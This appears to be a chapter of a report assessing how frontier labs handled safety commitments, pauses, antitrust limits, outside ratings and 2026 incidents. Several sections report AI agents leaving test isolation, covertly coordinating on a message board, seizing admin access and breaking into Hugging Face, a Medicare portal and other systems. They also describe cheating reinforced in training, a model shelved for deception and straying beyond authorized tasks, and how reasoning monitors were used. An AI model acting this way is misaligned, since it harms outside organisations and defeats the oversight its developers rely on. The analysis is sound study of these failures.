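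| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such responsibility |
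| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

OpenAI did not abandon these commitments in May, since it has not replaced the older framework. Writing a narrower document also makes legal sense, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own document has good reason to leave out anything the law does not require. But SB 53 attaches penalties to the narrower document, while OpenAI's promise to stop at critical capability is in the older framework, which it can rewrite whenever it likes.

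OpenAI faced a test of that promise in August 2026, when it made a preliminary finding that Astra, a model in development, might have critical cyberattack abilities. It had intended to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, because the 2025 text didn't specify the safeguards such a model would need. It announced new safeguards and paused some training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain pointed out that by September OpenAI had classified Astra as critical without finishing the update. The threshold did slow OpenAI down, but the company was deciding how to resume safely while already under pressure to resume.

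A lab can also change its framework by removing a category of risk. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered persuasion, but the 2025 version does not. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm and that other policies dealt with it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the old top risk level for persuasion described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It is hard to see why the harm from a model that could do that would not be severe.

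### Releases and training that labs held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The company gave it to selected organizations instead of releasing it generally, so that they could repair important systems first. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this but gained prestige and close ties with some very large customers. By November it was selling the same underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Fable, which has strong safeguards, was available to everyone, and invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

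Limiting a release reduces the chance that a customer will misuse a model, but it does little about the danger while a lab is training the model or using it internally, which is when the incidents of summer 2026 occurred. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic then disclosed that, after incidents of its own, it had paused some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before going back.

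Both labs kept working on other things, and both paused only after something had gone wrong. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Stopping is the minimum one would expect of any company whose product had escaped from a test. It is a better sign that the labs used the time to build monitoring that can halt a dangerous run automatically.

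In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, before the model could cause an incident in the outside world. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers and users intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

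This is the best evidence of restraint in OpenAI's record. The company had a finished or nearly finished product, gave a safety reason for holding it back, and accepted a delay while rivals kept selling theirs. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably lost weeks of sales rather than a whole model generation. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them or strays outside its instructions. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if only its safety staff were worried about a model that customers loved.

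Anthropic's main example of voluntary restraint came on November 30, when it announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) Amodei said the company had decided to require better alignment and security for the model's weights than it had at the time. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

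Anthropic's revised policy did not require this delay in a close race. The delay therefore counts against the view that labs do only what they must, but it also depended entirely on the judgment of the people in charge. Smaller-scale research continued. The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), announced a pause in general releases of new frontier models until the company improved its filters against misuse. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. That wait is directly relevant to the danger that AI will speed up its own development. If building a model and using it to build the next took 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15 percent.

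Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that a six-week training delay at one lab would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. The figure is modeled rather than measured, but a small effect is plausible because rivals keep training and Anthropic continues its other research during the delay.

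The forecast suggests that one lab delaying alone for a few weeks gives the world very little extra time. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect and align its next model before training it, and six weeks of work on that could be worthwhile even if the rest of the industry didn't slow at all.

### The call to pace the frontier

By then the labs' leaders had called for the whole industry to slow down. In June 2026, the same week OpenAI called for governments to set the rules, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter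 within hours.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons on September 12 for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

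He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic would do so immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

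Sam Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk endorsed the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. President Trump soon rejected the idea as a gift to China, and two days after the essay appeared he called its premise a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). The White House later moved partway toward the labs' position. By Amodei's account, it has since backed industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

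Dave Karpf, who has long studied the writings of technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but still distrusts the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every step would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any step that got in its way. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." The first objection is weaker than it seems, because a rule that suits the most careful company might still be a good rule. The objection about revision is stronger, because Anthropic had revised its promise to pause seven months earlier.

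### The antitrust problem

Competing companies that agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, which exists to stop rivals from restricting supply and raising prices. An agreement among labs to train models more slowly could look similar to a court. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists a pause triggered by agreed safety thresholds as a useful form of cooperation, but it also lists restrictions on output as a legal danger. Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit may deter labs from cooperating even if they would win. Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on this in 2024.

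On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They claim that the companies harmed subscribers by coordinating to slow development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In its coverage of the suit, the Associated Press noted that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

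Under US law, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies actually agreed, and similar public statements alone aren't enough. Even a weak case gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep its executives from discussing training schedules with rivals. This legal risk is a good explanation for the lack of a private pact, but it doesn't explain a failure to slow down independently, because no antitrust law forbids a lab from slowing down on its own. The labs could also jointly ask Congress for a binding limit, since US courts generally protect companies that petition the government together, even for a rule that would reduce competition.

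### Can a lab slow down alone?

Anthropic slowed down alone in November, so the claim that no lab can do so is literally false. Rosenbacke and colleagues state the defensible version, that each company can slow its own pace but not the others'. The forecast of 2 to 3 days and Gan's model of racing labs both support this version.

Amodei's case for continuing depends on what he calls a "race to the top". He writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which soon take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead, but concedes that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore pulling its rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. That is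 a poor trade if, as he believes, the best practice in the industry is still far from good enough.

Pressure from rivals is a valid excuse for a lab that did nothing to create it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the labs helped create it, telling Axios that the race might have stayed milder if they had lobbied for laws making their own pledges binding, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. His argument applies less to some labs than to others, since some have supported binding rules that others opposed. But even a lab that asks for a common limit has to explain why it doesn't use whatever freedom it has to hold back in the meantime. The delays of 2026 suggest that labs can hold back for at least several weeks.

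The claim supports the critics' case more than it rebuts it. A custodian must be able to decide when to stop. If competition takes that power away from every lab, better boards and internal policies won't restore it, and only someone who can bind all the labs will. Amodei accepts much of this and wants legislation, but he rejects a halt because he thinks it is infeasible and is unwilling to let authoritarian states get ahead. This doesn't settle whether a government would use such power well. When the labs' leaders said in September that they wanted help to slow down, the president initially refused.

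### What stays out of sight

Labs publish their promises and usually choose when to announce their restraint. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee disclosed two formal delays only because he was testifying at a trial, and OpenAI and other labs may have had other delays that they didn't announce. Executives may also have refused when staff asked for more time, which a lab has even less reason to publicize. We therefore can't tell how often a lab chooses caution by comparing its known acts of restraint with its known broken promises. Publicizing restraint also has commercial value. Nolan observed that Anthropic and OpenAI, both then preparing to go public, seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without losing customers.

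The published frameworks are easier to judge, but loosening a rule doesn't always make it less safe. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It argued that the shorter schedule led to rushed work, which is believable, since a rushed test may miss what a slower one would catch. A change in May 2025 is harder to defend. In what it called a minor revision, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

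The important revisions are those that change what a lab must do when caution would put it at the greatest disadvantage. By that measure, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened their commitments, because each has reserved the right to take fewer precautions when its rivals do. Better reporting partly makes up for this by letting outsiders see the risk, but it gives them no way to stop it.

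Labs have paused, and some of the pauses were probably costly, but in each known case the lab itself decided how long to wait and when its precautions were good enough to continue. No lab has yet shown publicly that it will stop at a limit it set in advance, let someone else judge when it may resume, and stay stopped while a competitor goes ahead.

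## How labs handled incidents involving their own AI agents

In 2026, AI agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organizations' computers while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing them. The labs' responses are good evidence of their competence, because staff had to make decisions before they knew how serious the incidents would become.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

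OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It intended the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and some inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

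The dates below come from that summary, the longer technical report OpenAI published with it, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI service, which agents then start using as a message board |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and some of the internet access |
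| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the internal service |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test and the message board; on-call staff advise that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity crashes the service; OpenAI discovers the takeover and shuts the service down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after fixing the weaknesses it has found |
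| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate; it begins stopping the tests, connects them to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits its role |
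| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report and plan of action |

Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and some 700 took part in the attack. The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but it found no tampering with its public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the company later found five customer datasets among the data accessed.

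Hugging Face detected the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI began investigating eight days after the break-in started and three days after Hugging Face went public. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face also published a technical postmortem first. Fortune (2026) was reporting on it in late July, about four weeks before OpenAI published its own.

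### The warnings inside OpenAI

Staff might understandably have misjudged the June 27 alert, since hacking is expected during a hacking test and the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own research network. The July 7 restart is harder to excuse because OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over a shared service. It closed the specific holes they had used and resumed the tests, and the agents found others within a day.

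One of OpenAI's teams saw signs of the message board in late May, and its responders identified the board on June 27. Yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the board or grasp its significance. The company therefore had the crucial information twice and failed to get it to the people who needed it. It concedes that it escalated early warnings poorly and that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

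The delay may also have made the agents' behavior worse. During the weeks when agents had an unauthorized message board and internet access, OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack. It later found that elaborate cheating and unauthorized communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had then reinforced the cheating.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may overstate how well the monitors would have worked at the time, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation. Still, OpenAI could have turned on a safeguard it was already using elsewhere without any scientific breakthrough.

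We know much less about why people decided as they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from employees. Outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research also published an account, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warnings of May and June. A fuller answer may have to come from officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that a House subcommittee has asked OpenAI for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general has told it to preserve its records.

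The incident is good evidence of poor internal communication but weak evidence about motive. Nothing published shows that anyone kept the tests running for commercial reasons. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so greed isn't the obvious explanation. Staff may have been in a hurry, or they may not have understood what they were seeing.

### What OpenAI changed

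Besides pausing some training for two weeks, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, can use tools during trial-and-error training or evaluations. It also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

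The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. On June 27, staff let the test keep running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff in the same position would need a reason to let it continue, provided that the monitor rated the alert as severe.

### The Medicare breach

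On June 19, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

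Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of what the company called billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded it.

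In Hollingworth (2026), *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticizes the slow disclosure, and according to the headline, three other government systems may also have been compromised. OpenAI took a month to tell the government privately. It had a sound reason not to announce a weakness in a government website before the government could fix it, but that doesn't explain the delay in private notification. A review of billions of runs probably turned up many leads to check, but OpenAI should have given priority to a confirmed break-in at a national health agency.

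OpenAI informed Hugging Face within a day of linking its agents to the attack. By then, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and gone to the police. OpenAI faced no such pressure in the Medicare case and took far longer to disclose the breach. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are what one would expect if OpenAI discloses faster when it is likely to be found out. However, the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI went looking for it and reported it.

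### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, nine days after the disclosure, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic urged other labs to conduct similar reviews.

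Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have had internet access and found that six had led to unauthorized access. Four of the six affected the same organization. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the earliest case dated from April and quotes Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic said it had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It said they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the test environment, and that they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

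This failure was simpler than OpenAI's because Anthropic had forgotten to put up a barrier, so the models had none to defeat. But that does not entirely excuse them. In a later assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about the reckless behavior of one model, Claude Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said its first search had relied on AI agents to find relevant transcripts quickly and had missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering records for METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts.

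Anthropic responded quickly once it knew there might be a problem, but it was slow to notice one. The January break-in went undetected for about seven months and the April one for about three, compared with eight days for the attack on Hugging Face. The Anthropic cases were much smaller and therefore easier to miss. But Anthropic found them only when a rival's accident prompted it to look, so it can't have been monitoring its tests closely.

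### Negligence, or an accident any developer would have

Not For Private Gain concludes that the Hugging Face attack was probably foreseeable and avoidable, because OpenAI saw warnings and carried on. It quotes an OpenAI employee as admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while."

The labs' defenders can answer that both companies investigated themselves and published embarrassing details. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI argues that the whole industry faces this danger because many other models will soon be as capable. Meta has also had a similar incident. On this view, anyone who builds agents this capable will have accidents, and the public should want developers who admit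 to them.

That defense is persuasive for accidents in general but less so for these, which involved unused monitors, warnings that did not reach the right people, and a connection nobody had checked. An outside expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the Hugging Face breach, though he acknowledged he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, examined the attack in its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. A more serious possibility, in its view, was that current training methods can produce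 agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel shifts blame from the company to the model. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They want the law to hold companies liable instead of treating their misconduct as a technical mystery.

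OpenAI's experiments partly support them. When it ran the models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold, so OpenAI's choices about the test clearly mattered a great deal. But the setup did not make the attack inevitable, because some agents on the message board recognized the hacking as unethical and refused to join in. How OpenAI trained the models presumably mattered too, and the company is also responsible for that.

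The disagreement affects the case against private labs. If ordinary carelessness caused the breach, a more competent operator could have prevented it, which supports the comparative charge against OpenAI. If the training methods are at fault, a government project using the same methods would have the same problem. That would weaken the comparative charge but strengthen the absolute one, because labs would be building agents that nobody yet knows how to control.

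### The trouble with counting incidents

A lab that searches harder for incidents finds more of them, which makes it look more dangerous. In a hypothetical case, one lab's agents cause 10 break-ins and the lab finds and discloses 8, while another lab's agents cause 40 and it discloses 2. The second lab has the better public record despite having four times as many break-ins. Anthropic's count rose from three to four because it widened its search. A lab that has announced no incidents may have been careful, or it may not have looked.

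There is also no base rate to compare these numbers with. Six affected runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure covers one kind of test at one company, while OpenAI's review covered billions of runs of many kinds. After Anthropic's first announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The UN panel says that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, and cites aviation as a field that learned from systematic incident reporting.

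How quickly a lab acts on a warning is a fairer measure than how many incidents it reports, though outsiders still depend on the lab for the dates. OpenAI does badly by this measure. It is unknown whether a government would do better, because no state-run frontier project has published a comparable record, and a government might classify a similar breach. The Australian documents are slight evidence that slow escalation isn't limited to companies. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

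## Outside ratings and the differences among labs

Each lab decides how hard to look for its own accidents and which ones to publish, so outsiders have tried to rate the labs on common criteria. The ratings vary widely. Defenders cite this variation as a reason not to condemn the labs as a group, while critics point out that even the highest ratings are poor.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise. They used an absolute scale,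 from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F, and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators within each domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
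| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | No |

The existential safety domain is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. It covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+. Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the top three labs. Those labs scored higher than the rest because they had done more research and supported outside researchers more. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention."

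Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing more than offsets its D+ in this domain. That weighting is reasonable in a measure of general responsibility, but it makes the overall grade a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because openness about a model doesn't make up for being unable to control it.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and Axios noted that several of its reviewers are significantly worried about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" on the institute's web page for the Index. Companies also score higher on one indicator if they endorse a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Strict reviewers could explain why all the grades are low, but they don't easily explain the gap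 between Anthropic and xAI, since the same panel graded both. The Index is therefore better evidence about how the labs compare than about whether any of them is good enough.

The four companies that didn't answer the survey also ranked lowest, which weakens the comparison. Careless companies may be less likely to answer surveys, but reviewers may also have treated missing evidence as a sign of poor safety, and answering the survey is one of the indicators. The institute concedes that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

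The evidence also predates the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had just taken the lead in risk assessment, partly because of the breadth of its testing, but the reviewers had warned that every lab was neglecting the risks of using models internally. They had also warned that OpenAI finished its external testing only after a period of broad internal use.

### Chinese and European labs

None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese AI regulation to avoid judging the companies purely by Western habits. The reviewers still marked the companies down and described leaving existential safety to government guidance as "complete passivity".

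That criticism is in some tension with the case against private labs, because critics who say companies should not decide how much catastrophic risk to take are partly asking them to defer to a public authority. Whether deferring is a fault depends on how well the government's rules address the loss of control over AI, which a grade for company conduct doesn't measure.

The Chinese labs also differ from one another. Alibaba Cloud did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers expected, and they credited it with properly handling an incident in which its AI acted without permission. Z.ai answered the survey and does some safety research. DeepSeek fell short on both and received an F.

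Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI law. It told Axios that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That argument doesn't address customers who want to remove the controls. Publishing weights also doesn't explain why Mistral has no published framework, or why, according to reviewers, its leaders consistently play down the danger. Mistral added that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, which is a fair version of the charge about rights, directed at its larger rivals.

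### Scoring the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses only what the labs' published frameworks commit them to. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. They scored 12 companies on each, from 0 percent if a framework didn't mention the practice to 100 percent if it was exemplary. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept for each type of danger, for example as a number of deaths. A statement that a company "may consider" doing something scores lower than a commitment to do it.

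Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The frameworks were especially weak in three areas. Every company scored 10 percent or less for committing to look for kinds of danger not already on its list, and below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. On loss of control, most frameworks described research the companies hoped to do instead of precautions they would take.

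Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational because nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop these practices. But AI companies also fall short on some practices that don't depend on difficult science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audits, and most scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, although a company could copy both practices from a bank.

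These scores measure documents, so a lab can do well by promising things it doesn't do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether its level was sensible. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped it write. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy, written before the company withdrew its promise to pause.

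Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but they differ on the middle of the field. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent for their frameworks, while the Index put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments, since other raters also count things like published safety research. Whether one lab in the middle ranks as safer than another therefore depends on what is counted.

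### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Public documents can't show whether a lab's account of its own models is correct. METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has been able to check Anthropic's account more closely. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

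In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

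The review is good news about the models of July 2026 but gives little reassurance about later ones. If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. METR reached a similar verdict in November on the danger that AI will speed up its own development. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

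Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

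Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These are good reasons to want an inspector with legal powers, but weaker reasons to dismiss METR's findings, because a reviewer captured by Anthropic would hardly have called Anthropic's report far from adequate. The reviews have also had some effect. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of an earlier risk report along the lines METR anticipated in its updated review.

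### The race to the top

If labs differ this much, a careful one at the frontier might make the whole industry safer by showing the others what is possible. This is Amodei's "race to the top" argument. He restated it in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI-policy advocate, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. He thinks the strategy works best from the frontier, so it gives a lab that fears powerful AI a reason to build the most powerful models.

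Amodei supported his case with choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological misuse and delaying Mythos. Calvin had listed evidence on the other side, such as $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. They are ordinary for a company determined to stay at the frontier, but this is a problem for his strategy, which requires Anthropic to keep doing the things that worry Calvin. The costly choices are evidence of sincerity, but to show that there is a race to the top, Amodei also needs evidence that rivals followed.

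In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the danger from misalignment in its own models, together with an independent review by METR. Four months later, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment, run by METR, of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). A practice that Anthropic had tried alone had spread to its three largest American rivals, though METR deserves some of the credit.

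Safety frameworks spread too, and 12 companies had one by the time of Stelling and colleagues' study. But the Seoul pledge required them, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause. Six companies that signed the pledge still had no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai.

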